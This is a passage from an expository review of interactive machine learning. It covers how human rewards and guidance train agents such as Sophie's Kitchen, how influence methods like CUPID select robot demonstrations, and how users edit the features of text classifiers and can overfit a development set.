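| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

Guidance from players more than halved the number of actions Sophie took and reduced failures by 38 percent. Failures fell because Sophie needed far fewer attempts to learn, 14.6 instead of 28.5. A larger share of those attempts failed, however, about four-fifths with guidance compared with about two-thirds without it.

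Undo reduced failures by 37 percent, but its effect on total training time is uncertain. The number of actions fell by 12 percent, and chance could easily produce a drop that size when players vary this much (p = 0.095). There is better evidence that Sophie reached the first success sooner, after 165 actions instead of 209. We can't tell from the percentages which redesign works better, because the two feedback-only groups differed so much from each other.

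Sophie's undo reverses an action in the kitchen but leaves the lowered value in the table, whereas undo in CueFlik restored an earlier model. Suppose a player accidentally sends −1 after a correct action with a value of 0.3, and the best value in the next state is zero. The value falls to 0.3 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.3) = −0.09, and Sophie also undoes the correct action. A player who notices immediately can replace the reward by sending another, because the program uses only the latest one in each cycle. Once the cycle ends, the player has to wait until Sophie tries the same action in the same state again, which the lower value makes less likely. Even then, a reward of 1 raises the value only to 0.24.

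Reversing the last step is also only one way to interpret negative feedback. Thomaz programmed Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned through spoken dialogue, to respond to "not quite" by staying where it was and letting the person lead it through the rest of the task. This works if the robot has stopped too early, whereas Sophie's reversal works if the last step was a mistake. Teachers may use the same phrase for either problem, so a robot with only one response will sometimes do the opposite of what the teacher wants.

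### Showing the next move before making it

Players could give better advice if they knew when Sophie needed it. In another version of the game, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action it might take next before choosing one. The robot looked from object to object when several actions had nearly equal values, and acted sooner when one action had a clearly higher value.

About 50 people played the game with or without this gaze. Thomaz counted Sophie as uncertain when she was choosing among at least three actions. The share of players' guidance that came at such moments rose from 36 percent without gaze to 48 percent with it, while the share that came when there were three or fewer actions fell from 85 to 79 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because moments with exactly three actions count in both. The comparison measures when people gave guidance, so it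 doesn't show that Sophie learned faster. It's also unclear why the timing changed, because gaze lengthened the pause when Sophie was uncertain, giving players more time to respond, whereas the pause without gaze was always the same length.

A study of the robot Leonardo gives better evidence that visible attention helps people catch misunderstandings. People taught Leonardo which button was which by pointing and speaking, then completed a task with it. With nine people in each condition, the average session took 105 seconds when Leonardo used gaze and other nonverbal cues and 176 seconds when it did not, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). People who could see what the robot was attending to checked the labels less often, asking it to point to a button 1.4 times on average instead of 6.9. They also adapted to its mistakes. If someone wanted to label the blue button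 but Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person would quickly label the red one instead.

A later prototype let people reward or punish an action before the robot had taken it. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) worked with Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot that spoke the name of its next planned action while carrying out the current one. The trainer had four buttons: a positive and a negative one for what the robot was doing or had just done, and another pair for what it was about to do. The researchers reason that people shout when a child walks toward a dangerous street, before the child has done anything harmful. A robot given this kind of feedback can learn to avoid an accident without first having to experience it.

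Nexi's learning method, TAMER, also uses reward differently from Q-learning. It predicts how the trainer would judge each action and picks the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up rewards from later steps, because a person who praises an action is assumed to have already considered its consequences. TAMER therefore avoids what happened in the example above, where each reward also raised the value of the step leading to it and so drove up the bowl's value. Knox and colleagues taught the physical robot to face its trainer and keep its distance, but had not yet compared training with and without feedback on intended actions.

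### Later evidence on what people mean by feedback

The kitchen was a small, predictable world, and Sophie began with no learned values and could not process language. A current agent built on a language model can take "pick up the bowl next" as an instruction, so its user doesn't have to use rewards to give advice, as Sophie's players did. But it can still be unclear what a thumbs-up or a "no" refers to. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists several possibilities, including a particular action, a wrong guess about the person's goal, a general preference and the limits of acceptable help, and argues against treating them as interchangeable.

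Sophie's players could communicate with her only through the channels the game provided. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) removed that restriction by asking 34 people to describe in their own words how they would help two robots that were learning by reinforcement. One was a cleaning robot that used Q-learning, and the other was a robot arm that had to push a box of medication across a table. The participants watched videos from early, middle and late in training and gave 204 responses.

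The participants suggested giving positive and negative feedback on what the robot had done or might do next, along with corrections, demonstrations and information such as a map of the room. Some would have deliberately left the robot alone. Others would have changed the robot or its task, by adding a sensor or removing some of the vases it had to avoid. People could not do most of this through an interface that accepts only rewards. But the participants only described what they would do. They never taught a robot, so they didn't have to deal with one that failed to respond. The study is good evidence of what people would like to convey, but it did not test whether robots would learn better if people could convey it.

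How much people want to direct a learner also depends on the task. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) examined 104 pairs of people in which one taught the other through free-form messages over ten games. Only 6 percent of the games contained a direct command, while 63 percent contained an evaluation and 34 percent a description of what was good or bad. The paper attributes the shortage of commands to how hard it was to put the best route into words. In Sophie's Kitchen, players could easily indicate the next step with a click, which may partly explain why so many tried to.

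The teachers in those pairs typically began with descriptions and moved to evaluations as the learner improved. A teacher's standards can also shift as the learner improves, so "good" may mean "good for a beginner" early on and later apply only to a correct performance. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, earlier methods, including TAMER, wrongly assumed that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behavior. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) describes research suggesting that people judge a learner by comparing how it appears to choose its actions with how they want it to choose, which could explain the mismatch. If so, a teacher might reward a poor action because it is a step in the right direction, then stop rewarding it once the learner can do better. Q-learning would treat this as a change in how good the action is.

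Chatbot users also give ambiguous feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that it often showed dissatisfaction without enough detail to show what the chatbot should change. One participant's example was "No, I want you to do what I said earlier". *Learning through Discernment* (2026) addresses ambiguous positive feedback in a small language model that learns from users' reactions. A classifier checks whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the result before it is scored, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm and silence. The same rule in Sophie's Kitchen would have excluded rewards that players sent as encouragement, although a program would have difficulty recognizing these from a number alone.

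*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) separates advice from feedback in much the same way as Sophie. It tests agents that learn a user's preferences in tasks such as online shopping. Some agents could ask for clarification before acting, some received corrections afterwards, and some had both. Agents that relied on corrections alone made many mistakes at the start, because they could learn only after getting something wrong. Agents that could only ask beforehand had trouble when the user's preferences changed. They kept acting on what they had learned earlier and rarely asked, even though they were consistently wrong.

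## Robots trained on demonstrations: which ones to keep and which to remove

Sophie's players could reward the robot or point to the next object, but they could not show it how to bake the cake. Many robot arms learn from such demonstrations. A teacher performs the task with the robot, by guiding its arm or steering it with a controller, and the software records what the robot observed and how it moved at each moment. The software then uses these recordings to learn a policy, the rule that picks the robot's next action from what it observes. A teacher with a hundred recordings has to decide which ones the robot should learn from, and keeping the ones that look best can be a poor choice.

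### Copying one action at a time

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the teacher's action in every recorded situation. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1 ÷ nT) × Σ ℓ(s, a; θ)

The sum covers every step of n demonstrations, each T steps long. At each step, the robot observes state s and the teacher takes action a. The term ℓ measures how badly the policy predicts a from s. A common choice is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the teacher's action. This loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

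The loss measures the policy's error at each moment separately, in states that the teacher reached. When the robot works alone, its own actions determine which states come next. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used a supermarket task in which a robot lifts a milk carton out of a box from above, sets it on a table, grips it again from the side and puts it on a shelf. If the first grip is slightly off, the robot may set the carton down in a spot that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and the second grip may miss.

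Such errors can grow quickly as tasks get longer. For a rough calculation, suppose a policy makes one error per thousand steps in familiar states. If it recovers at once from every error, it takes 0.1 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task. If it never recovers, because each error leads to unfamiliar states, it takes about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first average to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 18.8. Real policies fall between these two cases.

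This is also why it's hard to judge a demonstration by looking at it. If a teacher fumbles the carton, lets go and tries again, the recording may be the only one that shows the robot how to recover from a bad grip, but it may also teach the robot to fumble. Which effect is larger depends on the other demonstrations and on the situations the robot encounters, so the only real test is how well the trained robot does over complete runs.

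### Tracing a run back to the demonstrations

The direct way to measure a demonstration's effect is to retrain the policy without it and compare the results. Doing this for 200 demonstrations means training 200 more policies and running each many times. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates all the effects from a single trained policy.

The researchers first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, scoring each run +1 for success and −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, CUPID estimates how much each recorded moment of each demonstration made the action more likely. A demonstration gains points for its influence on successful runs and loses points for its influence on failures. CUPID then drops the demonstrations with the lowest totals, or picks those with the highest totals from a pool of new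 recordings, and the researchers train a new policy on the resulting set.

The influence of one recorded moment on one of the robot's actions is:

I = −∇log π(a′ | s′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here s and a are the state and the teacher's action at one moment in a demonstration, and s′ and a′ are the state and the robot's action at one moment in a run. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of numbers for how fast a quantity changes as each of the policy's parameters increases. So ∇ℓ(s, a) describes how the parameters affect the loss at the demonstrated moment, and ∇log π(a′ | s′) how they affect the log probability of the robot's action.

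H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the gradient of the demonstrated moment into the parameter shift that would result from giving that moment slightly more weight in training. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. I is positive when giving the demonstrated moment more weight would make the robot's action more likely.

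The score of a whole demonstration d is then:

Ψ(d) = average over runs of [(R ÷ T) × Σ I]

R is the run's outcome, +1 or −1, T is the number of steps, and Σ I is the total influence of every moment in the demonstration on every action in the run. Suppose one run succeeds and another fails. After dividing by T, demonstration A has an influence of 0.6 on the success and 0.1 on the failure, so its score is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Demonstration B has influences of 0.2 and 0.8, so its score is −0.3. Removing a demonstration should change the average outcome by about −Ψ(d) ÷ n, so CUPID predicts that the robot would do better without B.

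The prediction relies on several approximations. It uses the effect of a tiny change in a demonstration's weight to estimate the effect of removing the demonstration. It also estimates each demonstration's effect separately, then adds the effects together, so it can miss cases like the two identical wrong labels described earlier, where removing either one alone changed nothing. The robots in these experiments used diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Such a policy has no simple formula for π(a | s), so Agia and colleagues had to substitute a related quantity that they could compute.

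The scores are also noisy when there are few runs, but CUPID only has to rank the demonstrations roughly correctly. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on the hardest one. Scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### Successful demonstrations that made the robot fail

Agia and colleagues built a different flaw into the demonstration data for each of three tasks with a real robot arm. Every demonstration completed its task, so deleting failures could not have improved the data.

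In one task, the robot had to tuck a box under a low shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed the box being slid into place, and 40 showed it being picked up and repositioned first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the box looked. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time, so CUPID had no successful runs to use. Because each run counted as −1, the demonstrations that contributed most to the sliding got the lowest scores. New policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID chose picked the box up more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of runs.

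In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. If a second book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically so that the second book would not fall.

| Demonstrations | Background | Correct pull |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with the book alone | white | horizontal |
| 20 with a book on top | white | vertical |
| 40 with a book on top | dark | vertical |

Both pulls appear equally often, but against a white background the horizontal one is three times as common. The original policy often pulled horizontally when it saw white, much as Kevin's classifier recognized his blue coat, and it succeeded in only 44 percent of runs. CUPID raised this to 84 percent. When it filtered the existing set, it removed half of the demonstrations and left a better balance of pulls and backgrounds. Each success rate comes from only 25 runs, but a gain of ten successful runs is unlikely to be luck.

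In the last of the three tasks, the robot had to tie a rope around a cleat in a figure of eight. The 160 demonstrations had four levels of quality, and the lower levels included uneven pacing and repeated attempts. CUPID improved the success rate by an average of 38 percent across its two uses, removing old demonstrations and adding new ones.

The best amount of data to remove varied widely between tasks. Agia and colleagues also tested CUPID on three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a standard benchmark, with 300 demonstrations each. For lifting an object, about 15 percent of the data was enough for the best performance. For a two-arm task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the demonstrations, chosen by a variant of CUPID, performed better than the published policy. For the third task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. CUPID ranks the demonstrations but doesn't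 determine how many to remove, so someone who routinely deleted the bottom third would have made the third policy worse.

### When the better-looking data is worse

Agia and colleagues report that intuitive measures of quality sometimes led to worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. They compared CUPID with DemInf, which favors demonstrations that are diverse as a set but predictable in their actions. In the box task, DemInf rated the pick-up demonstrations low because their movements varied more. It removed demonstrations of both kinds fairly evenly, and the resulting policy still slid the box. In simulation, removing the demonstrations that people had labeled lowest in quality raised the average quality of the data but made the policy worse on two of the three tasks.

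The comparison on the box task is uneven, however, because CUPID's test runs took place after the researchers had changed the box, while DemInf uses no test runs and so could not have detected the change. Much of CUPID's advantage there may come from testing the robot under the conditions it would face, which a teacher could also do without any influence formula. Quality measures also helped where sloppy demonstrations were the problem. On the rope task and the simulated tasks, the variant of CUPID that weighted influence and a quality score equally did best, but it did poorly on the box and book tasks.

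The selected demonstrations also helped a policy other than the one that had produced the scores. Agia and colleagues used the sets chosen for the box and rope tasks to fine-tune π0, a large model pretrained on data from many robots, and its performance also improved. Broad pretraining had evidently not stopped bad demonstrations from harming the model's performance.

### Noisy scores and too many grasps

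Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, found that straightforward influence scores are noisy and favor redundant data. Their method needs a small set of good demonstrations, held out of training, and scores each recorded moment by how much it would help the policy reproduce them. They trace the noise to averaging. A recorded grasp can teach a robot a lot about grasping and almost nothing about reaching, but an average over the held-out set mixes both. They therefore keep only the best match:

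score(s, a) = the largest value of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a) over all held-out moments

Here g is the gradient of log π for a given state and action, scaled to length 1, so two moments match well if they would move the parameters in the same direction. The method leaves out the Hessian to save computation.

Suppose there are ten held-out moments. A good grasp that matches one of them at 0.9 and the other nine at 0 has an average of 0.09, which is lower than the 0.10 average of a mediocre moment that matches all ten at 0.1. Taking the maximum instead ranks the grasp higher, at 0.9 to 0.1.

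The redundancy appeared when Lee and colleagues selected individual moments. Grasps got a disproportionate share of the highest scores, so the selection left out the reaching movements that lead up to them. They solved this by averaging the scores within each demonstration and keeping or removing the whole demonstration. CUPID already ranks whole demonstrations, so the criticism about selecting moments doesn't apply to it, though the one about averaging does.

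In simulation, the method started with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations of putting a soda can in a bin, and almost all the ones it kept were successful. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for the best competing method. With a real arm, the method started with 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana, and the policy succeeded 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for the best competitor. These problems are easier than CUPID's, because anyone watching the recordings could have removed most of the failures. Lee and colleagues also had the method keep as many demonstrations as there were successful ones, a number a user would know only after checking them all.

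In a harder test, the demonstrations included no failures to remove. The robot had to learn to move a banana from 80 demonstrations of moving a peach, a mango, a snack or a pack of gum. Lee and colleagues kept the half that best matched ten banana demonstrations, and the policy trained on that half succeeded 93.3 percent of the time. Selecting demonstrations by the similarity of their images and actions led to a 20 percent success rate.

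On the banana-grasping task, taking the maximum also chose better demonstrations than averaging did and produced a more successful policy. But Lee and colleagues compared it with an averaging version of their own method, not with CUPID itself, which also learns from failed runs. It's therefore unclear whether their method or CUPID would do better on the same data.

### Teachers who record and judge their own demonstrations

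In all of these experiments, an algorithm chose which demonstrations to remove. Few studies have let end users choose which of their own demonstrations to delete and then tested the retrained policy. We don't know whether users would find the harmful demonstrations or just delete the untidy ones, as the quality measures tended to do. Research with ordinary users has mostly looked at whether they can record a usable demonstration, recognize a failed one and repair it.

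*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of recording demonstrations. Eight people recorded 168 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to pick up a peg, take a measurement with a probe and wrap a cable, with several arrangements of each task. The robot replayed nearly all of the demonstrations at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

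| Way of teaching | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | 88.0%, 17 seconds | 83.0%, 20 seconds | 58.1%, 24 seconds |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 seconds | 80.3%, 39 seconds | 53.1%, 65 seconds |
| Hand gestures | 92.7%, 38 seconds | 72.2%, 42 seconds | 48.8%, 75 seconds |

Guiding the arm was the fastest method for every task, and all eight participants found it the easiest. The joystick worked best for the peg, which mostly required moving straight down. With so few participants, the smaller differences in success mean little. Replay is also easier than learning, since the robot only has to repeat a recording in the arrangement where the teacher made it. Even so, close to half of the cable replays failed, typically because of slipped grips or incomplete wrapping, so it is worth replaying a demonstration before adding it to the training set.

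Participants repeated a demonstration and discarded the earlier attempt in about 3 percent of cases, or roughly five recordings. Vanc and colleagues observed that later attempts were usually more direct and more reliable. This kind of removal is worth studying, but there were very few cases, and no policy was trained on the results.

After watching a replay, a teacher still has to judge it. For *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and recruited 40 passersby unfamiliar with robots. After up to three minutes of practice with a game controller, each person had one chance to make the arm fetch a jar of topping and pour it over ice cream. They then watched a replay that paused ten times. At each pause, they rated how much of the task was complete, from 0 to 100, and separately how good the performance was.

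Thirty-four of the 40 demonstrations succeeded, in many different ways. Fourteen people shook the jar slightly to check the grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to check their aim. An algorithm that rewards smooth, direct movement would probably give their demonstrations lower scores because of these checks.

The completion ratings separated success from failure well. The failed demonstrations all ended below 90, while the successful ones averaged 98.8. Ratings of how well a robot performs can be much less informative. In an online study by Yu and colleagues, people watched recordings of a robot making tea. In one, the robot dropped the cup at the start and then carried on through the remaining motions. Viewers who rated its performance gave it 91 out of 100 at the last step, close to the 95 for a flawless run, while viewers who rated completion gave it 23. A tool that asks users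 to pick out bad demonstrations should therefore probably ask how much of the task got done.

Recognizing failed demonstrations is not enough to find all the harmful ones. The people in the lobby could see whether the topping had landed on the ice cream, but CUPID's harmful demonstrations had all succeeded. Yu and colleagues suggest using completion ratings to filter demonstrations, but they did not train policies to test whether this helps.

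### Keeping the good half of a demonstration

Deleting a long demonstration because of one bad step also discards the steps the teacher did well. The system that Ajanović and colleagues built for the milk carton lets people replace only part of a demonstration. While guiding the arm, the teacher marks key points that divide the task into segments. If the second grip fails, the teacher can have the robot carry out the earlier segments by itself, stop it at a key point and demonstrate the rest again. The new recording overwrites the old one from that point on.

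The change takes effect quickly because the learner is simple. It finds the recorded point closest to the robot's current position and time in the task, then moves the robot toward the point that came next in the demonstration. Retraining takes a few seconds on a laptop, and once the teacher has overwritten a segment, the robot no longer follows the old points.

Sixteen people, 14 of whom had never taught a robot by demonstration, tried teaching with key points and the usual method of demonstrating the whole task at once. Both methods allowed corrections, but with the usual one the teacher had to grab the robot's arm at the right moment and then let go. Many found this difficult and kept guiding the robot to the end, in effect giving a new demonstration. One participant liked the key points because "I could 'save my work'". Another had set too few, so the robot ran past the place where the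 correction was supposed to start, and the participant had to reset it.

Ajanović and colleagues scored people by how few attempts they needed before the robot succeeded. The average score was 65.5 with key points and 51.1 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.98). Ten people did better with key points, five did better without them and one did equally well with both methods. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30 percent of the time. People's preferences did not match their results.

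Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring revision by users, because people chose what to replace and the researchers then tested the retrained robot. But it compares two ways of teaching that both allow revision, so it can't show how much revision helped. In a better test, users would remove some of their own demonstrations, and researchers would remove the same number from the same full set, once with an algorithm and once at random. They could then train a policy on each of the three reduced sets and compare complete runs. The random removals matter because some datasets, like the one for lifting, can lose most of their demonstrations without harm, so any method of choosing would look good on them.

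A robot can also work out which part of a task it is missing and ask for it. *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning* (Diehl, Chakraborti and Ramirez-Amaro, 2025) describes a pilot study of a robot that could put a plate in an open drawer but could not open the drawer. The software searched for the smallest change to the situation that would let the robot finish with the skills it had, then showed a person the result, an open drawer, in virtual reality. Five doctoral students needed 61 percent less time on average to demonstrate only the missing part than to demonstrate the whole task, and in every case the robot could then plan the rest. But each task had only one gap, and the time saved would probably shrink if the robot lacked several skills.

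### Editing what the robot concluded

The teachers so far could change only the recordings. In *iRoPro*, Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2021) let them edit the rule that the robot derived from a recording. A person guides the arm through one action, such as moving a block from position A to position B, and the software compares the facts it detects before and after:

conditions = facts that were true before and are no longer true

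effects = facts that are true now and were not true before

For the block, the conditions are that it is on A and B is clear. The effects are that the block is on B, A is clear and B is no longer clear. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then combine this action with others to solve tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

The comparison finds only facts that changed. The block was uncovered both before and after the move, so the software does not list being uncovered as a condition, and the planner might have the robot move a block with another one on top. More demonstrations with an uncovered block would not fix this, but the user can fix it by adding that condition. The planner applies it the next time it runs, and the movement does not need to be retrained.

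Twenty-one people tried the system on a two-armed robot, eight of them with no programming experience. Twenty completed all the tasks, averaging about 41 minutes for the six main ones. Their first instinct was often to add something new, as it was for the non-experts who kept adding data to poor models. When a task required an existing action to work on another type of object, 14 of the 20 wanted to create a new action, although changing one setting would have been enough. By the sixth task, all of them were using the system with little or no help.

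Some participants received conditions that the robot had inferred, and others entered all the conditions themselves. Those who received inferred conditions tended to leave them unchanged, even where an extra condition would have made the action more widely usable. Those who entered their own took longer to create an action but were faster at later tasks that required changing conditions. Total times were nearly the same, at 41.0 and 41.4 minutes. The comparison is only suggestive, because Liang and colleagues added the group without inferred conditions partway through the study, after noticing that most of their first five participants had not edited the inferred conditions.

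## Text classifiers whose users choose which words count

The people who taught a robot arm to move blocks could correct its conclusions directly, and users of text classifiers can do something similar. A user who knows that "goalie" signals an email about hockey can tell the system so, instead of labeling another hundred emails for the word to appear often enough for the system to learn the link.

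### How a word becomes evidence

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest ways to sort text, counts how often each word appears in the messages already filed in each folder. For a new message, it gives every folder a score:

score of folder c = Pr(c) × the product of Pr(w | c) over every word w in the message

Pr(c) is the share of the labeled messages that are in folder c. Pr(w | c) is the probability of word w in that folder:

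Pr(w | c) = (p + F) ÷ (the sum of p + F over all the words the classifier uses)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's labeled messages. The extra count p, usually 1, keeps the product from becoming zero when a word has never appeared in the folder.

Suppose a classifier uses only three words and has learned from five messages about hockey and five about baseball.

| Word | Times in hockey | Times in baseball | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball |
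|---|---|---|---|---|
| canadian | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| player | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bat | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If a new message contains only "canadian", the classifier gives hockey a probability of 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. If the user deletes "canadian" as a feature, the message contains no evidence, and the probability drops to 50 percent.

Deleting "canadian" also affects messages that never contained it, because the probabilities in each folder have to add up to 1. Without it, "player" has a probability of 5/6 in hockey and 5/9 in baseball, so a message containing only "player" goes from an even split to 60 percent hockey. If the user instead raises the extra count for "canadian" in hockey from 1 to 3, the same message goes from an even split to 45 percent hockey. With thousands of words, such shifts would be tiny. Adding a word that appears in none of the labeled messages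 changes almost nothing until the user raises its extra count for one of the folders.

### Correcting the reasons for a prediction

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a system should show users the reasons for each prediction and let them correct those reasons. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes this approach, explanatory debugging, as the first to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning. In Kulesza and colleagues' example, Alice wants her colleague Bob's emails about hockey in her sports folder and his emails about work in her project folder. If she labels one of his hockey emails "sports", the label doesn't indicate whether she chose it because of the topic or because Bob sent the email.

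Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program. For each message, it showed a word cloud in which the largest words were the strongest evidence, along with a chart of how many messages each folder held. Another panel listed every word the classifier used, with a bar for each folder. Users could add and delete words, drag a bar to change the extra count p, and undo as many steps as they liked. As a user labels more messages, F grows and would gradually outweigh a fixed p, so EluciDebug rescales p to keep the user's adjustment in proportion. This is one way to stop later training from overriding a weight the teacher set by hand.

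Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Everyone started with ten labeled and 1,185 unlabeled messages from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see the explanations and edit the words.

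| Average per person | Labels only (37 people) | Explanations and word editing (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | none | 34.5 |
| Words removed | none | 8.2 |
| F1 with the words in the tool | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labeled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could edit words built better classifiers within the tool than people who couldn't, and understood them much better. They learned that words with no obvious link to a sport could still count as evidence. Few people in either group understood that folder size also mattered.

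The gain in F1 depends, however, on limiting how many words the classifier uses. To keep its explanations readable, EluciDebug started with the ten words that had the highest information gain, meaning those whose presence revealed most about the right folder. The label-only group's classifiers stayed at ten words, while those of people who could edit grew to about 36. When the researchers later retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, the label-only group's scored higher. Word editing improved the classifiers more per action, and the label-only group was never ahead after the same number of actions. But labeling is quick, and half an hour of it produced the best classifiers in the experiment.

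Word editing therefore looks most useful when there are few messages to label or when the user needs a change right away. The editing tools may also have discouraged people from labeling. Three people who had them labeled no messages, while every label-only participant labeled at least 56.

Naive Bayes is easy to edit because each word has its own visible weight. Researchers have to reconstruct something similar for neural networks. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) describes FIND, a 2020 system that uses word clouds to show what a neural text classifier has learned and lets users disable features.

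### Explanations that users can't answer

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who could not correct what they saw. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), which reports two online experiments with 180 people each, again using emails about hockey and baseball. The first experiment used a weak classifier that was trained on 16 emails and was 76.5 percent accurate. The second used one that was trained on 200 emails and was 94.4 percent accurate. Participants reviewed 20 predictions, with or without the three most influential words highlighted. Some could give no feedback, some could confirm or correct each label, and some could name three words that should count.

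With the weak classifier, explanations raised frustration and lowered trust, while being able to give feedback did the reverse. People therefore had the worst experience when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. The two effects were additive, with no sign that the lack of feedback made explanations more annoying. Participants' comments suggest that they were mostly annoyed by how poor the classifier was, which the highlighted words made obvious. With the strong classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on frustration. People trusted that classifier less when they were asked for words but shown no explanations than when they were neither asked for words nor shown explanations.

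Many people also expected the classifier to improve without feedback. Of those who could not give the weak classifier feedback, 53 percent predicted that it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13 percent recognized that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Users who expect a system to improve on its own have little reason to look for a way to correct it.

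Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the participants' feedback only after the experiment, so participants never saw it take effect. The researchers raised the weight of each suggested word by 20 percent for the sport the participant had chosen and lowered it by 20 percent for the other. This brought the weak classifier's average accuracy on separate test emails to 86.2 percent. Adding the participants' labels for the 20 emails brought it to 83.6 percent. The feedback was equally useful whether or not people had seen the explanations, which suggests that much of the benefit in EluciDebug may have come from the words people supplied rather than from what the explanations taught them. However, EluciDebug's explanations were far more detailed than three highlighted words.

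### When editing words stopped helping

These gains came from classifiers trained on 10 or 16 labeled examples. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied classifiers with hundreds or thousands of examples. They suspected that fast, interactive tools lead people to fix the problem in front of them in ways that make the whole model worse. Users may trust their own knowledge too much and remove words that the model was using well. They may also rely too heavily on feedback about the current model and fit the model to the few examples behind that feedback, much as CueFlik's users tried to raise the accuracy graph.

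To find out what drives people's choices, Wu and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers to judge 56 words each as relevant or irrelevant for telling positive movie reviews from negative ones. Each word came with ten snippets from reviews and two invented scores, presented as a model's performance with and without the word. There was no model, and the researchers chose the scores so that they would contradict common sense about as often as they agreed with it. The scores for "awful" were 97 with the word and 51 without it, as one would expect, but those for "amazing" were 52 with the word and 94 without it.

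A word's emotional strength and its scores both influenced people's decisions, but emotional strength had about three times as much weight. The scores had the most influence on decisions about neutral words. People took longer to decide when the scores conflicted with what the word suggested.

The next experiment used real models and 25 people from a university who had studied or built machine-learning systems. They had more training than the teachers in most of the research described so far, so their mistakes are unlikely to come from ignorance of overfitting. Wu and colleagues split the reviews three ways for each person:

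- 400 reviews trained the model.
- 100 reviews formed a development set, which produced the scores on the screen.
- 2,500 reviews formed the held-out test set.

The separate test set matters because anyone who repeatedly adjusts a model to do better on the same reviews is in effect training it on them. According to Wu and colleagues, some interactive tools, including EluciDebug, have no development set, so their users can overfit the test data without any warning.

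The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it started with about 6,460 words and short phrases. Participants reviewed the 56 terms with the highest information gain one at a time, and saw the model's F1 score on the development set with and without each term. If they judged a term irrelevant, the system deleted it and retrained the model. Participants deleted 28 terms on average, and for about half of those, the displayed F1 score was higher without the term.

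F1 on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so participants had reason to think they were improving the model. On the test set, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Wu and colleagues report that chance could explain the fall (p = 0.23). Their figures are not quite consistent, since an average fall of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 among 25 people would normally be stronger evidence of harm than that p-value indicates. Either way, the deletions did not help on average. Scores also rose and fell along the way for people who ended with a gain, and the researchers found nothing that set those people apart.

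The small development set probably explains much of the gap. With 100 reviews, one review is worth about one point. Removing a single word changed the score on the screen by four or five points on average, which is a lot for one feature among thousands and was probably mostly noise. Keeping the higher of two noisy scores raises the reported score even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose two models each get 77 of 100 reviews right on average, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who always keeps the model with the higher score will see an average of about 79.4, but the models they keep will still average 77 on new reviews.

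The participants rated the scores' importance at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for their own sense of the word. Apparently, scores can influence enough decisions to overfit a model even when people say they mostly disregard them.

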